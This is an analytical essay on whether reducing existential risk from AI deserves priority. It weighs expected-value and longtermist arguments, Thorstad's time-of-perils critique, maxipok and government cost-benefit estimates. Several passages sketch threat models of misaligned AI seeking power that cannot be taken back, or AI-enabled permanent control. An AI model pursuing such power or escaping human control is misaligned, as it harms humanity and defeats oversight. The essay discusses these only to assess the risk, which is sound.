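# Should AI Existential Risk Come First? The Case for Priority and the Non-Consequentialist Objections

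## What it means to put AI existential risk first

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited researchers in the field, and the heads of the three leading AI companies. Some people go further and hold that a given decision-maker's next unit of money, work or attention should go to reducing this risk before any other cause, including malaria and climate change. This view, the priority claim, depends on moral premises at least as much as on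 facts about AI.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Most writers use a definition close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). Extinction is the simplest case, and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) adds two others: a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia in which civilisation survives in a terrible form. A war that killed most of the world's people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

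Loss of control over AI fits the definition less neatly, because people might live on under systems they could no longer switch off. Whether it qualifies depends largely on whether the loss is permanent, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that permanence is a matter of degree. Greaves imagines a worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future remains possible, so on a literal reading humanity has kept its potential. Greaves thinks the dictatorship should still count as a catastrophe because it makes good futures much less likely and bad ones much more likely.

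How bad human extinction would be also depends on what comes afterwards. Greaves argues that, from an impartial standpoint, the replacement of humans by another kind of being need not be a catastrophe, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient or go on to create many beings with good lives. Many people will not find this reassuring. Bostrom counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if it would be benign on some theory of value. But Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include machines.

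AI could lead to such an outcome in several ways. Developers train present-day systems by adjusting enormous numbers of parameters until the behaviour looks right, and cannot write the desired goals in directly. A very capable system might therefore pursue aims that conflict with human interests and gain power that nobody can take back. People might also misuse AI, for instance to build a biological weapon. Finally, a small group or an authoritarian ruler might use AI for surveillance, persuasion and control, making their removal from power unlikely.

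### First for whom, and in what sense

The clearest public ranking is the one the nonprofit 80,000 Hours publishes to help individuals choose a career. Its 2026 list of the world's most pressing problems puts power-seeking by misaligned AI first, followed by AI-enabled seizures of power and then pandemics. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk at the top since 2016, though its main article on the subject dealt chiefly with misaligned systems until *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). It estimates that extra work on the most pressing problems can do 100 to 1,000 times as much expected good as extra work on a familiar cause such as education in rich countries.

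Yet the list only ranks problems by how much good one additional person can do, given what everyone else is already doing. 80,000 Hours denies that all its readers should work on AI, let alone everyone in the world, since the world would then stop functioning. It would revise the list if enough people followed it. And since a person may achieve 100 times as much in a role that suits them, the best job for a particular reader may be on a lower-ranked problem.

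A foundation has a budget to divide, which changes what "first" can mean. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety research. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes its traditional method as equalising marginal returns, which means moving money to areas where a dollar does more good until the difference disappears. Once returns are equal, no cause comes first for the next dollar, although one may still receive the largest share of the total. Coefficient Giving also divides its money among several "worldviews", or sets of moral and factual assumptions, because it finds none clearly better than the rest. Its *Worldview diversification* adds that a smaller donor, or one with firmer convictions, may sensibly concentrate on a single area.

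Its spending matches that description. In November 2026 it increased its commitments to the recommendations of GiveWell, a global health charity evaluator, to $4.5 billion for 2026–2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Its largest-ever grant pays for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). By comparison, its grants for technical AI safety totalled $157 million in 2025.

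These sums show that AI does not take the whole budget. They are weaker evidence of which cause the funder thinks most important, because they also depend on timing and staffing. Reid explains that the funder expects more donors to enter global health soon and wants to spend now, while saving a life costs less. Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because its grantmakers have little spare time and may use it to help create organisations that can absorb more money later. The Gates Foundation also made a large AI commitment in 2026, but for another purpose. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the foundation will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers.

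A government can prioritize AI risk without spending money on it. A legislature might treat AI risk as its most urgent business, pass strict rules for developers, and still spend a thousand times as much on hospitals. Unlike a private donor, it would also be acting for citizens who disagree about what matters. For humanity as a whole, the 2023 statement calls only for *a* global priority and names two others beside it, so a signatory could consistently put nuclear war first.

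Ranking AI risk first means holding that work on it does the most good. Calling that work a duty adds the claim that someone who could do it and chooses otherwise acts wrongly. Bostrom does not make this further claim. He proposes "maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. But he offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and he grants that there are other moral ends.

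### Expected value and the comparison of causes

Arguments for the priority claim usually compare options by expected value: the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a town can afford either a clinic that will certainly save 50 lives or a sea wall that will save 10,000 lives if a great flood comes and none if it does not. If the chance of the flood is 2%, the expected value of the wall is

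0.02 × 10,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 200 lives.

The wall comes out four times better than the clinic, even though it will most likely save nobody. People who accept the priority claim tend to find this result natural. Many of its critics either don't, or accept it for floods, whose frequency engineers can estimate from records, but are reluctant to extend it to events that have never happened.

An older article, 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, applies the same arithmetic to extinction. It multiplies a 3% chance of extinction from all causes over a century by a population of 10 billion to get 300 million expected deaths. That figure measures the size of the problem, but the value of working on it depends on how much the work lowers the chance of extinction. A programme that cut the chance from 3% to 2.99% would save one million lives in expectation, counting only those 10 billion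 people.

Funders and career advisers often compare whole causes on the three criteria in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability*: how much better the world would be if the problem went away (importance, or scale), how little attention it already gets (neglectedness), and how solvable it is (tractability). Coefficient Giving wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it has chosen its causes this way since its earliest days. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit as a fourth consideration.

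The test becomes a calculation once tractability has a unit. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* reports that the organisation settled on the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. If a disease kills a million people a year, the world spends $1 billion a year on it, and doubling the spending would prevent a tenth of the deaths, then the second billion would save 100,000 lives at $10,000 each. If the world were spending only $100 million, and doubling that sum had the same effect, each life would cost $1,000, so neglect alone would make the cause ten times as cost-effective.

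Proponents favour numbers, even rough ones, because intuition handles scale badly. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites a well-known study in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. The inputs are much less certain for AI risk, however, than for a disease. Nobody can count past cases, the scale is an expected value, and the figure for tractability is a judgement about research and policy whose success may never be visible. Estimating the scale also requires answering the moral question of whether people who do not yet exist should count.

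### Four views of right action

Suppose a woman has promised to pay for her brother's operation, then learns that the money would do more expected good if she gave it to AI safety research. According to consequentialism, the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. On this view, she should fund the research if it would still do more expected good after counting the harm of breaking her promise.

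Deontology is the view that some acts are forbidden, required or permitted for reasons other than their overall consequences, such as rights, consent and promises. A deontologist will say that her promise binds her even when breaking it would produce somewhat more good. (Deontologists disagree about whether a large enough disaster would release her.)

According to the contractualism of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. To find those principles, a contractualist compares what people stand to lose, one person at a time. The brother would lose his operation, while each person the research might protect would lose a tiny reduction in their chance of dying. If the contractualist does not add those tiny losses together, the brother has the stronger complaint, however many other people there are.

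Common-sense morality, the moral judgements most people make without any theory, also favours the brother. It includes special duties to those close to us, and it limits what anyone must sacrifice for strangers. Even if she had made no promise and had no brother, it would let her spend a good part of the money on her own life.

On each of the last three views, consequences can be important but do not settle everything. Bostrom, by contrast, starts by assuming that the value of lives adds up and does not depend on when they occur. He presents this as a simplified version of one class of theories and does not defend it against the others.

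### The five steps and where objections fall

The case for the priority claim runs through five steps.

1. **Stakes.** An existential catastrophe would be far worse than the losses other causes could prevent.
2. **Probability.** There is a real chance that AI will cause one.
3. **Effect of effort.** More money or work would lower that chance appreciably.
4. **Rule of choice.** The better option is the one with the higher expected value.
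5. **Duty.** The decision-maker ought to take the better option, and does wrong by choosing another.

Anyone who wants only a ranking can stop at the rule of choice. The table places the main objections.

| Objection | Step it attacks | Kind of objection |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future will be short or thinly populated anyway | Stakes | Disputes a number |
| An outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the absence of future people is no loss (the person-affecting view) | Stakes | Rejects the step in its usual form |
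| Catastrophe from AI is much less likely than proponents think | Probability | Disputes a number |
| The evidence justifies no single probability (deep uncertainty) | Probability | Rejects the step |
| Extra work barely changes the risk | Effect of effort | Disputes a number |
| Tiny probabilities should not govern choices, however great the stakes | Rule of choice | Rejects the step |
| Many small claims cannot outweigh one large claim | Rule of choice | Rejects the step |
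| Family, promises or fellow citizens may come first | Duty | Rejects the step |

The two kinds of objection call for different answers. Suppose a proponent estimates that AI safety work does 50 times as much expected good per dollar as the best global health charity. If a critic thinks catastrophe is ten times less likely than the proponent does, AI safety work still does five times as much expected good as the charity. If the critic thinks it is a hundred times less likely, the charity does twice as much. The proponent and the critic disagree about the probability, but both accept that multiplying it by the value at stake should decide the matter, so better evidence about AI could bring them together. Someone who believes that no probability is justified can't do this calculation. Changing that person's mind requires an argument about what rational belief requires, rather than another forecast.

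The person-affecting view falls somewhere in between. It excludes future generations but still counts everyone now alive, so the stakes can still be calculated, though the total is much smaller. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that its ranking depends heavily on such premises. If it set aside both future generations and animals but still expected transformative AI as early as 2030, AI and biological risks would plausibly remain at the top because of the danger to people alive today. If it also gave up its views about how soon and how profoundly AI will change the world, its special focus on catastrophes, and its willingness to back uncertain work for the sake of expected value, global health might come first.

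Someone who rejects a step in the argument for priority can still think AI risk matters. A deontologist may deny that expected value determines what people owe one another and still hold that no company has the right to expose billions of people to a danger they never accepted. That person would demand that developers stop, but might have no view on whether a donor's next dollar should go to AI safety or to mosquito nets.

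## The argument from the size of the future

The best-known argument for ranking existential risk first is that a catastrophe would take away humanity's whole future, as well as the lives of the people alive at the time. In the classic example, from 1984, the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with one that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the second war kills 80 million more than the first, which makes it about 1% worse if only deaths count. Parfit thought it was many times worse, because survivors of the first war could rebuild over some centuries, whereas nobody would ever live again after the second.

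Extinction would bring other losses. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad mentions several that Parfit and later writers have described: shared projects would stay unfinished, every culture and family would end, and there would be no more art or science. These are serious reasons to prevent extinction, but nobody knows how to quantify them. The argument for priority relies mostly on the number of people who would never live.

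### From two wars to a ranking

In his cautious estimate, Bostrom assumes that a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. He also gives a far larger estimate of at least 10⁵⁴ years of life, assuming that future minds will mostly run on computers and spread through space.

The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the fullest version of the argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They conclude from four premises that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options get most of their value from effects in the far future, meaning everything after the next hundred years or so.

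1. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
2. Those lives would be good on average, and their value adds up however distant they are.
3. Some events would change the value of the future permanently.
4. People today can make the worst of those events less likely.

The first premise concerns the expected number of future lives, which can be far higher than the most likely number. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of no future at all should only halve the estimate. But if someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, and then comes to think there is a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, the expected number rises a hundredfold.

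For this reason Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴ lives. That figure assumes some chance that humanity will settle space. For readers who see no chance of that, they also use a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which is 10 billion lives per century for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

The second premise is a moral claim, and it is false on a person-affecting view. Greaves and MacAskill first assume it for simplicity, by equating value with total welfare, and later argue that the same conclusion follows from several other moral views.

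The third premise addresses the concern that the effects of most actions seem to fade. Greaves and MacAskill agree that many do, but they call extinction a persistent state, one that the world would stay in for an extremely long time, because an extinct humanity would not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another persistent state, since software can copy itself indefinitely and does not age. After such a takeover, the future might still be full of beings, perhaps spread across the stars, and the loss would then be in how well or badly they lived.

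To see what the fourth premise contributes, suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. On the restricted estimate, the expected gain is

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁶ lives.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with mosquito nets costs about $4,000, so saving a million people that way would cost about $4 billion. On their main estimate, the same project is worth 10¹⁶ lives, and no health programme could save that many.

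They make a similar calculation for AI. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they regard as highly conservative, and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen work would reduce that risk by one hundredth. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁵. Even on the restricted estimate, the work would save a billion lives in expectation, at $1 each.

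Greaves and MacAskill's other examples do much worse on that estimate. Pandemic preparedness costs about $5,000 per life saved and further asteroid detection over $3 million, so mosquito nets save lives more cheaply than either. Someone who expects a future of modest size therefore has to rest the argument on AI, where Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence. Someone who uses the larger estimates can also appeal to asteroids and pandemics, but the conclusion then depends on small chances of vast populations, and many people reject choosing on that basis. Even if the argument succeeds, its reach is limited, because the standard case concerns a small set of risks and a small set of choices, as Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*.

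### If every century is as dangerous as this one

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that people should maximise expected value and that the value of future lives can be added together. He still doubts the conclusion, because humanity can last ten thousand more centuries only if it survives each of them, and preventing a catastrophe in this century does not reduce the dangers of the next.

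He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. And every catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. The chance of surviving two centuries is (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

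At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of getting through this century rises by f·r. Getting through is worth v for the century itself, plus v(1 − r)/r for the future that begins when it ends. Together these come to v/r. The value of the project is therefore

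f·r × v/r = f·v.

The risk r cancels out because a higher r means there is more danger to remove, but also that humanity is more likely to die out soon afterwards. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth one century.

People often put existential risk first because they think the danger is very high. In this model, a high estimate doesn't strengthen their case, and it weakens it if the project removes a fixed number of percentage points. Taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century, but taking one point off a 20% risk is worth only a twentieth of a century, because the future it saves is much shorter.

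Applied to Greaves and MacAskill's own figures for AI, the model raises the cost of saving a life from $1 to $2,000. If each century has 10 billion lives and a total risk of 20%, with AI only a small part of that risk, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001%, it saves 500,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. AI safety work is still twice as cost-effective as mosquito nets, but a critic who thought the money would lower the risk by only a third as much would now prefer the nets.

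Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, identifies the same problem in a calculation by Bostrom, who multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of one percentage point and got 100 million lives. Those 10¹⁶ lives would be spread over a billion years, so the reduction has to apply to the chance of humanity dying out at any time in that period. A project that makes only the present century safer achieves far less.

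More generous assumptions strengthen the case less than one might expect. Suppose the value of a century grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. At a constant risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a century at today's value. If settlers spread through space in every direction, value might grow with the cube of time, and the same cut would be worth about 60 centuries. At a constant risk of 0.2%, it would be worth 75 million centuries, so growth mostly strengthens the case for people who think the risk is low. Assuming that a project lowers the risk in every future century also adds little. With no growth and a risk of 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century.

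The model's weak point is its assumption that the risk stays constant. At 20% per century, the chance that humanity lasts another 10,000 years is about one in five billion, and few people could justify being that confident that it won't. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes this objection, citing the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. It adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than people suppose. A lower risk would raise the value of removing any particular danger, but this point is of little use to someone who thinks the risk from AI alone is high.

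### The time of perils

A person who believes that the present risk is high can still expect a long future if they think the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the technology to destroy itself before it learns to control that technology. On this view, civilisations that survive the period become relatively safe.

Suppose that only the present century is perilous, and that the risk afterwards falls to a low level, s. Surviving this century is now worth v/s instead of v/r, so cutting its risk by a fraction f is worth

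f·r × v/s = f·r·v/s.

If the present risk r is 20% and the later risk s is 0.1% per century, a project that halves the present risk gains 0.5 × 0.2 × v/0.001, or the value of 100 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the same project would be worth only half a century, so the assumption about later centuries multiplies its value by 200. The gain also now depends on the present risk, which it doesn't when risk is constant. With s fixed, doubling r doubles the gain.

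The advantage shrinks if the perilous period lasts longer. Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a 20% risk in each perilous century. The table gives the results in centuries of human existence.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
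| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One will be safe after the weekend and should spend heavily on getting through it. The other faces the same risk for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

For the gain to be as large as 100 centuries, the risk has to fall two-hundredfold soon and stay low for a thousand centuries on average. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate requires an even lower risk, since an expected future of 10,000 centuries corresponds to a steady risk of only 0.01% per century.

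A proponent need not be certain of any of this. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20%. Halving the present risk is again worth about 100 centuries, nearly all of it from the optimistic case. Thorstad's result therefore does not refute the argument for anyone who gives the time of perils a serious chance. It does show that the argument depends on that chance, so proponents need a reason to think humanity will become safe, as well as a large number of possible future lives.

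Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad doubts that any familiar improvement is large enough. If a government representing 5% of the world's people came to act for everyone, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, well short of what the argument needs.

A second, economic reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people who become richer gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the threats that worry most proponents come from new technology. The model also assumes that the world spends the optimal amount on safety, but in practice each country would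 rather leave the expense to others.

Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these hazards account for very little of the present existential risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth.

That leaves advanced AI, which Bostrom suggested in 2014 might place civilisation under a single authority able to manage every existential risk. Such a system could monitor the whole world for engineered viruses or preparations for war. It could also compare copies of itself with the original to keep its aims from drifting over the centuries. If the greatest danger lies in building the first machines more capable than people, humanity may have to face it only once, because machines that turned out safe could help control later ones.

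Thorstad does not assess these ideas in *High risk, low reward*, because he thinks they raise too many difficult questions for one paper. In an earlier paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) judged the arguments that do not appeal to AI too weak. His doubts about wisdom, wealth and space therefore leave open the explanation that matters most here, which is that AI itself will make the world safe. But evidence that AI is dangerous is not evidence that it will later do this. Even if developers learn to make AI systems do as they are told, rival governments could use obedient systems to invent new weapons, and the risk might not fall at all. Someone who puts AI first because of the size of the future needs some reason to expect that the risk will fall.

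### Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

An authority strong enough to keep humanity safe for a thousand centuries could also decide how people live throughout that time. If it governed badly, much of the future's value might be lost without any existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi discuss this possibility in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They accept that the far future deserves great weight but reject maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe.

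They imagine a time when small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. If a good future without that government has a value of 1, the two options compare as follows:

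without the government: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99;
with the government: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Maxipok favours the government, even though the government lowers the expected value of the future. The extra safety adds 0.01, but the lower value of the futures in which humanity survives subtracts 0.05. MacAskill and Assadi call the first effect existential impact and the second trajectory impact, and Maxipok counts only existential impact.

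The rule would be reliable if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nothing people did could produce a future in between. A permanent loss of 5% would then be impossible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one, much as a planet's gravity captures a passing object. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is morally best and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out.

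Another argument for maxipok is that value has an upper limit, which any flourishing civilisation would come close to. One reply is that a ceiling on goodness is plausible but a floor on badness is much less so, because a world full of suffering can apparently always get worse by getting bigger. Bad futures would then differ enormously in value, and even a tiny chance of the very worst ones could make the expected value of humanity's survival negative, which would count against maxipok.

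The last argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other, so a society that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi leave open whether this is true, but deny that it would establish Dichotomy. Different groups might control different parts of space, and only some might put their share to the best use. The total value could then fall anywhere between the extremes, and a small shift in control would change it only slightly.

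Another possible defence of maxipok is that only extinction may have lasting effects, while the effects of even dictatorships and world wars fade over the ages. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support the narrower rule of keeping a civilisation of human origin going. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would not violate that rule, so work on making AI share human aims would no longer be the top priority. The defence would save something like maxipok but undermine the usual case for putting AI first.

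MacAskill and Assadi also think the defence is wrong. They consider it at least as likely as extinction that events this century will lock in values or institutions, making them almost impossible to change later. A government could give an AI system the task of enforcing a constitution for ever. Groups could also divide up distant star systems, which may be so easy to defend that the first division never changes. Even short-lived events could matter, if a dictator used ten years in power to secure another twenty and developed powerful AI in that time.

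MacAskill and Assadi therefore want people who care about the far future to work on a wider class of problems, including any decision that could change the future's expected value by at least a thousandth. Examples include the legal rights of digital beings, the ownership of space, and who controls advanced AI. This argument gives little support to funding mosquito nets instead. Many of the new priorities still concern AI, and *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, says that none of this makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms. The argument mainly undercuts the claim that reducing existential risk is the only thing that matters for the long run.

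Some readers of the paper have replied that it attacks a claim Bostrom never made. He called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and one wrong answer doesn't refute a rule of thumb. The fair test is whether people who follow it usually do better than people who follow some other rule. On this view, Dichotomy can have exceptions. It may be enough that most ways of locking in a worse future would destroy more than nine-tenths of the future's value, since those would count as existential catastrophes anyway. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on, because rival governments that could never settle which values to entrench might still cooperate to prevent extinction.

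The reply succeeds against the claim that the world-government example refutes maxipok altogether. But a rule of thumb has exceptions, and they are likely to arise in decisions about how to govern very powerful AI, where more safety may mean permanent control by a few.

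## The argument from the lives of people now alive

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people now alive. Someone who gives no weight to future generations, or who doubts that humanity will ever leave the time of perils, may consider those deaths reason enough to spend heavily on prevention. But the same people will also die of disease and old age unless someone finds a cure. Some writers think advanced AI offers the best hope of one, so concern for present lives can also be a reason to build it quickly.

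### What a government would pay

Governments already put a price on small reductions in risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. US agencies estimate this value mainly from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

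Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this method to extinction in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). At $4 million per life, the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, so removing even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $1.3 billion. Shulman's example of a risk that small is an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs, which he said to expect in about one century in a million.

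Shulman later worked out the argument in full with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities from Ord, whose estimates date from 2020: over the next hundred years, 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

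1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over the century, this risk is about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. More than half of the total risk comes from AI, and Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative.

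They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They don't derive the 0.1-point estimate in detail, but they think it is modest, since the programme would have to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand worlds like ours.

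A cut of that size would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the cut, and with less cautious assumptions about the value of life and the discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

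Shulman and Thornley list about $320 billion of spending, most of it on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance. On their cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

Passing a cost-benefit test is also much easier than coming first. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. That is 20 times what Greaves and MacAskill estimate it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. If the cut were 0.5 points, each life would still cost up to $16,000. A donor who cares equally about everyone now alive might therefore prefer the nets to the programme as a whole. The AI portion would match the nets if $10 billion lowered the risk by 0.05 points, a far more demanding condition than the government's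 cost-benefit test.

### Whether the longtermist argument asks too much

Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on the size of the future, because that argument "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, even a tiny reduction in existential risk justifies an enormous sacrifice today. A government that followed this reasoning might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies and build sealed colonies underground, then cover the cost by raising taxes and cutting pensions and medical care. It would soon lose the support of most of its citizens. A policy based on what citizens would pay for their own safety rarely costs them much more than that safety is worth to them.

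They also argue that the more moderate policy would reduce existential risk by nearly as much, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and better monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point.

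Some projects, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund these up to the amount citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern. At $5 per American, that would raise $1.65 billion a year.

Ord rejected the charge of overshooting in an online discussion of the paper. He argued that people can believe everyone matters equally, whenever they live, and still limit what a government may demand of its citizens, just as people who care equally about foreigners do. Longtermists can also consider what voters will accept. Ord's long-term target for spending on existential risks is only 1% of the world's output. One of the paper's authors replied that the charge applies only to the argument from the vast number of future lives, and that gentler versions don't specify how much risk reduction a government must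 get for a billion dollars.

Ord is right that a longtermist need not demand extreme sacrifices. But the limits he describes come from other moral and political principles, so the size of the future no longer determines how much to spend. Cost-benefit analysis does give an amount, although it can be surprisingly large.

### How much to spend on AI safety

The economist Charles Jones considers AI separately in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

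In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x, so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction the person gets from current consumption c, and δ(x) is the chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the period, which falls as safety spending x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, with no weight given to future generations, and β discounts it because it comes later.

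Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and removing half of the removable part would take a full year's GDP. In the model, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

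These shares look too high, judged by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, but lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth only about $33,000 at $100,000 per percentage point. The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version, which measures the value of a life in years of consumption but treats ten years of income as a single unit. If both are counted in years, even the first dollar spent in the main case buys less than a dollar's worth of risk reduction.

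Spending would still be worthwhile if the risk were 5%, or if the first few billion dollars were much more effective than Jones assumes. Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion would lower the risk about 20 times as much as it would in Jones's main case, although part of that reduction comes from preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The case for a large safety budget therefore depends on how dangerous AI is and how much the spending reduces the risk, even when everyone agrees on the value of a life.

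### The case for launching soon

Jones's spending model assumes that someone will build advanced AI. If people can also choose whether to build it, its benefits count too. Lecture slides by Jones (2025) describe a companion model in which AI brings rapid growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People who are fairly tolerant of risk would accept a 33% chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because those who already live well gain little from consuming more. But if AI also halved death rates, even the cautious would accept about 25%, since they care little whether cancer or AI kills them.

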